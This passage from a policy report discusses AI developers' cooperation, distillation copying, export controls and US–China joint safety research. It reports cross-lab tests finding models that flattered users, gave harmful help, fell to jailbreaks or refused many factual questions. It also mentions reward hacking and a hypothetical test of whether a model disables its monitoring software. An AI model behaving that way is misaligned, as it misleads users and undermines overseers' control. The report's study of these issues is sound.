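The Forum also gives its members a way to cooperate against outsiders. A developer can copy some of a stronger model's abilities by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* says the copy may reach 80% to 90% of the original's performance with much less computing power.

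Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese developers who copy their models, according to a business blog's post, *Frontier Model Forum*. Askell and colleagues' conditions all favour this exchange. Copying hurts all three companies, and each can describe a suspicious pattern of questions without revealing how it trains its models.

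But the copying continued. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, of distilling its models on a wide scale. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers turned to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI made copying harder. If the three companies had been sharing effective methods and all using them, Google's models should have been about as hard to copy as the other two companies' models. Google may have acted more slowly, or the methods may work less well on another company's service. Some copying also involves no suspicious questions that a company could detect, because a developer can buy records of other people's conversations with a model, as Martindale (2026) notes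 in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

This cooperation is more likely to protect the members' lead over Chinese developers than to reduce competition among the members. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can agree to stop Moonshot from copying their models and still compete to develop the next one first.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies switched off some of their outer safeguards so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. They gave each other access to the models but did not share weights or explain their training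 methods.

Anthropic mostly used simulated situations in which a model had a chance to misbehave. OpenAI tested whether Claude followed its instructions when a user tried to override them, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts or deceived people to reach a goal. The main findings were mixed for both sides:

| Behaviour | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help much more readily than o3 or the Claude models |
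| Flattering or agreeing with users too much | Every model except o3 did this to some degree |
| Answering factual questions | The Claude models refused up to 70% of them in one test, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but made many more mistakes |
| Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini generally did better than the Claude models |

According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks better than ordinary chat models such as GPT-4.1.

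As with the two detectors at CERN, the tests were valuable partly because the testers were independent. A company that trains a model and also designs all its tests may miss the same problem in both training and testing. Anthropic also had an incentive to look hard for faults in OpenAI's models, but it reported that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models on most tests. It would not have published that result if it had only wanted to embarrass a competitor.

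The comparison was not entirely fair, because each company knew how to get the best out of its own models but had to guess with the other's. The companies had already released all six models, so no result could delay a launch. OpenAI later pointed out that GPT-5, which came out in August, did better on several of the problems, but OpenAI must have made most of those improvements before it saw Anthropic's results.

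The two companies remained fierce competitors. In early August, before they published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's engineers of breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

### What a training method is worth

Companies guard their training methods most closely because a rival can use them in its next model without anyone outside being able to tell. A company can block a customer who copies its model's answers, but it can't take back a method that a competitor has learned. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, explaining that it was removing information "that could accelerate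 other AI developers".

Methods have become more valuable as they have improved. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same computing power. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, covers Kaplan's figures in detail. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the front without ever exceeding that in a single training run.

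One such advance was large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and is rewarded for successful attempts. OpenAI used it to train o1, released in September 2024. Before this training, o1 was no better at predicting text than the older GPT-4o. Afterwards it scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. OpenAI hid o1's intermediate reasoning from users, partly to protect its advantage. Four months after o1's release, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, along with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. If OpenAI's secrecy delayed its competitors, it did so only briefly.

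Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year as methods improve. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. To measure how much capability extra computing power adds, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, in which the models differ in size but share the same training recipe. They credited better methods with any improvement in the leading models that computing power could not explain. The estimate is very uncertain because the three families gave results ranging from almost no fall to a fiftyfold fall a year.

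On their scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units, or anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. These figures give a rough idea of what Birch would gain if Alder, whose methods are more recent, explained them all:

| How much newer Alder's methods are | Computing power Birch would need without them to reach the same capability | How far they would move Birch forward at the usual pace of progress |
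|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times as much (1 to 2.7) | 1.6 months (0.5 to 2.7) |
| 6 months | 2.4 times as much (1 to 7.1) | 3.3 months (1.1 to 5.5) |
| 12 months | 6 times as much (1 to 50) | 6.5 months (2.2 to 10.9) |

Sharing six months of methods would therefore move a rival forward by about 93 days, the gap Raschka measured between the best American model and the best open Chinese one. That is a lot to give away for a promise of friendlier relations. In Armstrong's model, a leader that lost its whole lead would have no room for caution unless all the hostility disappeared too.

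In practice a rival would probably gain less, because it already knows some of the methods from published papers and from people it has hired, and it would need enough skill to use the rest. But the estimates come from models released up to 2025, and methods may have improved faster since then.

Some evidence suggests that methods matter less than this. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They attributed 80% to 90% of the leading models' performance to computing power. Companies' private methods mattered much more for smaller models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less computing power than others for the same result. If this still holds, sharing methods would help followers make cheap models but not catch up with the leader.

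But Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, whose gains depend heavily on newer methods. They also had to use outsiders' estimates of the computing power behind secret models, including about 4 × 10²⁷ operations for GPT-4.5. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, says people tend to overestimate these figures for Claude. If the same is true of other companies' models, the analysis credits computing power with some improvements that came from better methods. Leaving out the estimated figures did not change the main result, though, so overestimates are unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

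Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to run the experiments that lead to better methods. A laboratory with few chips could fall behind within a year even if it learned everything Anthropic knows today.

### Sharing how far they have got

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently begun to publish how good their models are without explaining how they made them. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Pachocki suggested that companies could adopt common limits on loss and not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

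Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own record, which included three unreleased models, and noted that "Labs rarely share this kind of data". The latest of the three, from November, scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI now knows that Anthropic has a considerably better model than any it has released. OpenAI might respond by speeding up, although it also has a stronger unreleased model.

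Kaplan doubts that a limit on loss alone would work. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scored higher on the index (149 versus 137), because o3's ability came from reinforcement learning. A company could also make its loss look worse without harming its product, since customers don't pay for low loss. It might then put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's abilities and of how much AI research the company's own models do.

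Such limits would need companies to share measurements that rivals could compare and trust. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the two companies measure loss on different data, so their figures are not directly comparable. Both companies have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside them. An evaluator could give competitors much of the assurance they need by confirming that a company is keeping to a limit, without revealing how it trains its models.

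### Has any of this slowed the companies down?

There seems to be no public evidence that the sharing has changed how quickly these companies release models, how much they spend or how much effort they put into safety. The Forum's progress update says the information helped its members improve their safety and security, but it gives no figures and no examples of a company delaying a model after a warning or cancelling research because another member had already done it.

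The companies have not slowed down overall. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The Forum's agreement had been in force throughout that year. Anthropic might have sped up even more without the sharing, but any restraining effect was too small to stop the acceleration.

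Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on the share of the company's research that AI does and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic says it would expect those figures to change if companies coordinated on the pace of development, so it does not seem to think the present arrangements amount to slowing down together.

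The sharing has probably made some models safer, because a company that learns of a jailbreak can fix it sooner. But these fixes rarely delay anything, so a company can share warnings freely and still develop new models as fast as it likes.

### What antitrust law allows

An agreement to go slower would do more to reduce competition, but it would be much harder to defend in court. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later four paying AI subscribers sued the four companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers would get less for their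 money.

The plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. To win, they will have to prove there was an agreement. Four executives who say similar things in public may have made one or may just have similar opinions.

If there was an agreement, the companies could not easily defend it by saying that it made AI safer. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that such arguments belonged in Congress, which could create an exemption if it thought competition in some industry was harmful.

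Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin reassuring the public about safety. Both could be right, because different kinds of cooperation carry different legal risks. In 2014 the American antitrust authorities said companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking the law, and warnings about jailbreaks are very similar. A promise to delay the next model is riskier because it is much closer to an agreement to sell less.

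An antitrust exemption looks unlikely for now. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies one, because they could use it to collude. President Trump has also rejected calls to regulate AI. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November 2026 for *AI & Antitrust*, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from the authorities.

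Guidance would make it easier for company lawyers to approve the kind of sharing the Forum already does. It would help less with a joint slowdown, because it does not bind the courts or prevent private lawsuits like the subscribers'. The experts' worry about an exemption is still reasonable, because there is evidence that some research partners have used joint ventures to compete less on price. A waiver could reduce that danger by covering only specified safety measures and requiring the companies to keep records of their discussions.

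### A delay without a partner

Anthropic has since slowed part of its own work without an agreement with its competitors. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its model weights. Anthropic did not have to share research or ask a court or a competitor for permission. Even the subscribers suing the company say they accept this kind of individual decision.

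The six-week delay was easier for Anthropic because it was ahead. The delay was less than half as long as its 93-day lead over the best open-weight model, and the company already had an unreleased model better than anything it sold. The same delay would have hurt a company struggling to keep up much more.

Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The pause might affect other companies more. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when one company convincingly commits to doing so, but OpenAI or Google could just as easily use the six weeks to catch up.

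## Research between the United States and China under export controls

American and Chinese developers who wanted to do research together would have to comply with export controls as well as antitrust law. Export controls forbid companies from sending certain goods, software and know-how abroad, or require them to get a licence first. Both countries have these controls, but they leave a lot of room for joint AI research because American officials wrote the AI rules mainly to limit China's computing power.

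### What American law restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the export rules that matter most for AI. An exporter has to check what it is sending, who will receive it and how the recipient will use it.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the requirement a year later. BIS said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the purpose was to restrict technology that China could use to modernise its military. BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training large models, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its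 TPP is about 15,800.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules on selling China the H200, which is as fast as the H100 but has more memory. BIS now considers each licence application on its merits instead of presuming that it will refuse. In May 2026, BIS confirmed in guidance that Chinese companies can't avoid the licence requirement by buying through a foreign subsidiary.

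BIS also restricts the machines that make advanced chips. In December 2024 it extended these controls to make it harder for China to produce such chips itself, and added 140 organisations to its Entity List, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). An exporter needs a licence to send a listed organisation almost any American product, software or unpublished technology, including items that other Chinese customers can buy without one. In 2025 BIS listed Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory. Exporters also need a licence for any product if they know that the recipient will use it for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

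Controls on a chip or a machine usually extend to unpublished technology, meaning the information needed to design or make it. An engineer exports a controlled chip design by emailing it to Shanghai, but also by explaining it to a Chinese citizen in California, even a colleague in the same office. Lawyers call the second case a deemed export. The rule does not apply to foreigners with permanent residence or refugee status in the United States. When BIS restricted AI chips in 2022, it left deemed exports out of the new licence requirement, but older controls on chip technology still cover them.

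### What researchers may share freely

American export law does not apply to published information. Anyone may send a paper, a dataset or code to China once it is freely available to the public. The exemption also covers a draft that a researcher sends to a foreign co-author, a journal or a conference, as long as the researcher intends to publish it if it is accepted.

A second exemption covers fundamental research, which means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Both companies and universities can do fundamental research. The exemption does not apply if the researchers accept limits on publication for commercial or security reasons, although a sponsor may briefly check a paper for its own trade secrets. The exemption also covers only the results, so a secret chip design that a scientist needs for an experiment is still subject to the controls, even if everybody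 plans to publish the results.

The exemptions apply even when the recipient is on the Entity List, but people don't always rely on them. After BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, the IEEE, a large engineering association that publishes journals, stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers. It lifted the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. Criminal violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a cautious lawyer has good reason to refuse something that is probably legal.

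### Model weights and rented chips

BIS briefly planned to control AI models themselves. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, added a control on model weights. The control exempted open-weight models and, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule stayed in the regulations until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed it on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the repeal also removed the control-list category for model weights. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, puts most of the Claude models released in 2026 below the rule's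 threshold, so it would not have covered them anyway.

The November rule is mainly about rented chips. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. BIS has now closed most of this gap by controlling the hardware. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China. Running at 40% of their top speed, that many chips would take roughly ten years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

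Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that social media companies use to choose posts. It also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on.

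### China's own controls

China's commerce ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added several kinds of AI, including systems that use people's data to recommend content to them. The American government was then trying to force a sale of TikTok's American business, and the new entry gave Beijing a say over the export of TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

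Chinese data law also affects joint research. A company must pass a government security assessment before it sends personal data on more than a million people, or any "important data", out of China. Officials define "important data" sector by sector. Since March 2024, data from international academic cooperation has been exempt if it contains no personal data or important data.

The Chinese government also worries about people leaving with what they know. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek had made some employees hand in their passports. These restrictions are informal, so a company can't look them up or apply for an exemption.

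### A joint study of dangerous behaviour

Suppose that Hickory, an American developer, and Ginkgo, a Chinese one, want to find out how to test AI models for dangerous behaviour and whether the same tests work on both companies' models. They give a model a task on a simulated company's computers and see whether it switches off the software that monitors it. Ginkgo is not on the Entity List and does no military work.

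| What they might exchange | Does American export law require a licence? | Would the companies offer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft papers and published results | No | Yes |
| Tests for deception or sabotage | Usually not | Most of them |
| Tests about making biological or chemical weapons | Possibly | No |
| Code that runs the tests | Usually not | Yes |
| Open model weights | No | Yes, since anyone can download them |
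| Hickory's private weights | Usually not, since the 2026 repeal | No |
| Questions sent to Hickory's model on its own computers | Usually not | Perhaps, for a limited test |
| More than 760 H100s' worth of computing power at an overseas data centre | Yes | They would not need it |
| Visits to discuss the study | No | Yes, if staff can travel |
| Visits that reveal controlled chip technology | Often | No |

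The papers count as fundamental research and need no licence as long as both companies intend to publish them. If Ginkgo demanded a veto over publication, the work would lose that status, but Hickory would usually still not need a licence because most unpublished AI methods are not on the control list. An American company can generally send unlisted technology to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence.

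Developers can share most test sets across the border for the same reason. The main exception is a test that contains dangerous information, such as detailed questions about how to produce a pathogen covered by BIS's technology controls. Test sets made from real conversations raise a different problem, because an American rule in force since April 2025 limits bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to Chinese companies. Hickory and Ginkgo could avoid this problem by inventing the conversations.

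Each company would also keep some tests secret for a scientific reason. If Ginkgo's next model trained on Hickory's test questions, it might pass them without behaving any better in other situations. The companies could instead run their secret tests on each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

The testing code is the least controversial part of the study. Developers already publish a lot of such code, and it reveals little about how they train their models. Hickory would be much less willing to share code from its training system, even where the law allowed it.

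Now that BIS has removed the category for private weights, the main barrier to Hickory sharing its weights with Ginkgo is also commercial, since Hickory would lose its business by doing so. Hickory might instead let Ginkgo send questions to its model. According to Wiley, BIS has historically not treated this as an export if the foreign user can't download the software or receive controlled technology. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic also barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate. Hickory would worry that Ginkgo might use the answers to train a competing model, so it could limit the number of questions or let an independent evaluator ask them.

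The companies would not need much computing power. Suppose they run 10,000 tests and the model produces 10,000 tokens, or pieces of words, in each. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, the tests would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single server with eight H100s could finish them in about seven hours, even at a tenth of its top speed. The November rule might still apply if the companies rented the server from a data centre that already served many Chinese customers, because the threshold covers the total computing power that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides to such customers.

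A Ginkgo researcher could visit Hickory's office in California and discuss the study at length. Hickory would have to keep the visitor out of any meeting about a chip it was designing. The visitor would also need an American visa, and perhaps the Chinese government's approval to travel.

Export law would therefore stop very little of this study. If Ginkgo were on the Entity List, the companies would need licences for nearly everything unpublished, but they could still exchange papers, public tests and open weights. Commercial secrecy is a bigger obstacle than export law for most of what Hickory and Ginkgo would want from each other. The fear of having to explain the project to a hostile politician may be too.

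### What happened to joint research

American and Chinese scientists have kept writing AI papers together. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* found that the number of joint papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest growth of the period. Will Knight (2025), writing in *WIRED*, counted 141 papers by researchers at institutions in both countries among the 5,290 at the 2025 NeurIPS, a major AI conference. That was 2.7% of the total, compared with 134 of 4,497, or 3.0%, in 2024.

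Joint research between the United States and China did not collapse after the chip controls began, but it was never a large share of the field. Joint papers also do not show that the leading companies cooperate, because university researchers write many of them. Some co-authors may have been former colleagues, or a student and a supervisor, who kept working together after one of them moved. AlShebli and colleagues (2024) studied 350,000 AI scientists and found that people who moved between the two countries often kept collaborating with scientists in the country they had left.

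The same study found that papers American and Chinese scientists wrote together had more impact than papers either country's scientists wrote without the other. The researchers compared similar papers to reduce the chance that this difference arose because the best scientists find foreign partners more easily, though such matching rarely removes the problem completely.

Political pressure has done more visible damage in other fields. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of many university scientists. The National Institutes of Health began investigating undisclosed foreign ties the same year. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) followed more than 113,000 American scientists and compared those who had worked with partners in China to those with partners elsewhere. Scientists with partners in China became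 less productive after the investigations began, especially when influential papers are given more weight.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) examines both countries. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who attended became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Scientists in China cited American research less, while American scientists cited Chinese research as much as before. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6%, but average productivity in China did not.

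Aghion and colleagues (2023) found some harm in China too. Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans published lower-quality papers after the China Initiative began, and the best of them were affected most. They also turned to other co-authors and to more basic research. Both studies may be right, because a fall in the quality of some researchers' papers need not reduce the number of papers the whole country publishes.

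None of these three studies is specifically about AI, and they measure the effects of investigations and hostility more than those of export controls. They are still relevant to a project like Hickory and Ginkgo's because a biologist who stopped working with a colleague in Shanghai usually had not broken any law and did not expect to, but had seen what happened to other people.

### Two chip industries

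Duplication is clearest in hardware, where China is paying to develop chips, chip-making machines and software that already exist elsewhere. In May 2024 it set up a third national fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion). Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chip makers adding capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

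Programmers have to repeat work as well. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and Huawei has built an equivalent, CANN, for its Ascend chips. In September 2025 DeepSeek released a model that worked on both from the first day, so programmers had already written and tuned the most important parts of the software for each. In January 2026 Zhipu, which can't legally buy Nvidia's chips without a licence, released an image model trained entirely on Huawei chips.

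The controls did not cause all of this. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the next year, long before the American restrictions on AI chips. It would have paid for some duplicate industry anyway, as it did with its space station. But the controls gave Chinese chip makers customers, which the subsidies had not. Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia while they could get its best chips. In October 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Beijing caused part of that fall, because by then Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy the weaker chips that Nvidia could still sell.

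American suppliers also cut more ties than the law required. Crosignani and colleagues (2024) found that suppliers affected by export controls became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the government had not targeted. A Chinese company that sees this happen to others has a reason to find a domestic supplier before it faces restrictions itself.

### Wasted work or a longer lead?

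Huang called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 because they had encouraged Chinese competitors. He had a financial interest, since Nvidia was losing billions of dollars in sales, but the duplicate chip industry supports his point. On this view, the controls make both countries spend money on the same research and leave each with less to lose from hostility. For example, if China buys no American chips, the United States can't threaten to withhold them.

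Others support the controls despite that drawback because they think the controls keep the United States ahead. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, made a similar argument in January 2025. A longer lead could also make the race less dangerous, as it does in Armstrong's model.

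There is good evidence that the controls have slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent faults and gone back to Nvidia's. The failure delayed DeepSeek and duplicated work, so it supports both sides of the argument.

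China has narrowed the gap with the United States despite the controls, to about three months by Raschka's measure. The gap might have closed completely without the controls, so this does not mean that they failed. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be about a million chips, at around 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of cooling and networking. Chinese developers were also renting restricted chips abroad, so what happened before November 2026 is a poor guide to what strict controls would do.

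The new rule may give a better test. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, and expects that Chinese developers may move training back to China. If the gap between the best American and Chinese models widens noticeably in 2027, the rule is a likely cause. If the gap keeps shrinking, China's own chips or better training methods are probably compensating for the rule's effects.

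The controls appear to have hardened rivalry between the two countries. On 29 September 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the two governments suspended both measures for a year (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). China had restricted other minerals before, and a single exchange could have had several causes, but the timing and the terms of the suspension make retaliation the obvious explanation.

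In Armstrong's model, export controls have the opposite effect to sharing research. They increase the leader's lead but probably also increase enmity, and the leader has more room for safety only if its lead grows proportionally more than enmity does. The leader also has to use that room, and Anthropic's six-week delay is one of the few cases so far of a leading American company doing so. The controls therefore seem more likely to have given leading companies more time than to have made them use it well.

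### Safety research that rivals could share

Even people who support the controls may want the two countries to work together on safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four areas of research: ways to verify what other developers are doing, shared protocols, technical infrastructure and tests of AI models. It assesses whether cooperation in each area could advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm.

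"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that verification and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. Verification research looks for ways to confirm that a developer is keeping a promise, such as not to use a particular data centre to train a model above an agreed size. Both sides have to trust the method, so neither gains much by developing it alone. A protocol is an agreed procedure, such as how to run a safety test or report an accident. One developer could follow another's procedure for reporting accidents without learning how the other trains its models.

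Verification carries its own security risks. A device that counts the chips in a data centre might also record what they are being used for, and a partner who helped to write its software might leave a backdoor. Each country's engineers would need to inspect every part, and might choose simple equipment that they can fully understand over more accurate equipment.

The Cold War provides a precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each, to compare methods of checking how powerful the tests were. The visits were possible partly because relations were already improving, but the experiment helped settle a technical argument about verification that had for years held up a treaty limiting the size of tests. The two governments had signed the treaty in 1974, and it came into force in 1990.

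Sharing tests of models is riskier than sharing work on verification or protocols. Bucknall and colleagues point out that testing whether a model can help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons involves information that matters to national security. Such a test shows a partner what the testers know about weapons, and the results show which model would be most useful for building them. Hickory and Ginkgo's tests for sabotage are much safer to share, though they could still help a company train a model to hide sabotage better.

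Research that poses little risk to security may still not reduce competition. Hickory and Ginkgo could agree on a perfect procedure for reporting accidents and still race as hard as before. Research on verification is more likely to reduce competition, because it could make an agreement to slow down possible. If a government can check whether its rival has stopped training larger models, it has much less reason to continue out of fear.

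### What the governments discussed in 2026

Official scientific cooperation has narrowed. In December 2024, the two governments renewed their science agreement, which dates back more than 40 years, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical technologies such as AI. Congress has restricted cooperation on space more tightly through the Wolf Amendment, but no similar ban covers AI companies.

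The two governments have started their own discussions about AI, separate from research collaboration. They held their first AI dialogue under the current trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

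The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more detailed agenda on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is close to Hickory and Ginkgo's study, and it would give companies some protection from political criticism if they ran a similar one. But sharing best practices can mean anything from a serious technical exchange to officials reading out summaries of public documents.

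Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It still leaves a lot undefined, because a human who approves a computer's targets every few seconds would count as involved.

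The two leaders went ahead with their meeting even though the rule on rented chips took effect that day. But fear of upsetting China may have delayed earlier restrictions. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have held back action against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. By early December, neither government had announced any joint AI research, and they were still arguing about chips.

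## Joint AI laboratories, planned and proposed

While the United States and China were still discussing how to test AI models, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) to make Europe more competitive. Other people have proposed much larger joint laboratories intended to end the AI race.

### What the seven states are building

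EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory with private funding and public computers. According to the Élysée, its founding partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl, and the American chip maker AMD. The participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year for five years. A GPU hour is one hour of computing on a GPU, the kind of chip developers use to train AI models.

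That would be enough to run about 11,400 GPUs all year. If they were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40% of their top speed, they would do about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year. That is more than it took to train most of the Claude models released in 2026, but a single run of that size would leave EFAI little computing time for experiments. The hours are also less useful if they are spread over several supercomputers, because the chips in a large training run exchange data constantly and so need to be close together.

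The founders seem to want to avoid copying what American companies already do. In the launch announcement, they promise research "beyond large language models", on projects too slow for venture capital and too demanding for university computers. They also promise open science, and hope the laboratory will lead to a new generation of European start-ups.

Those two promises may conflict. If EFAI discovers a better way to build AI and publishes it, American and Chinese companies with far more chips could be first to use it on a large scale, much as Celera used the public genome data. If EFAI holds results back to give European start-ups a head start, its research will be less open.

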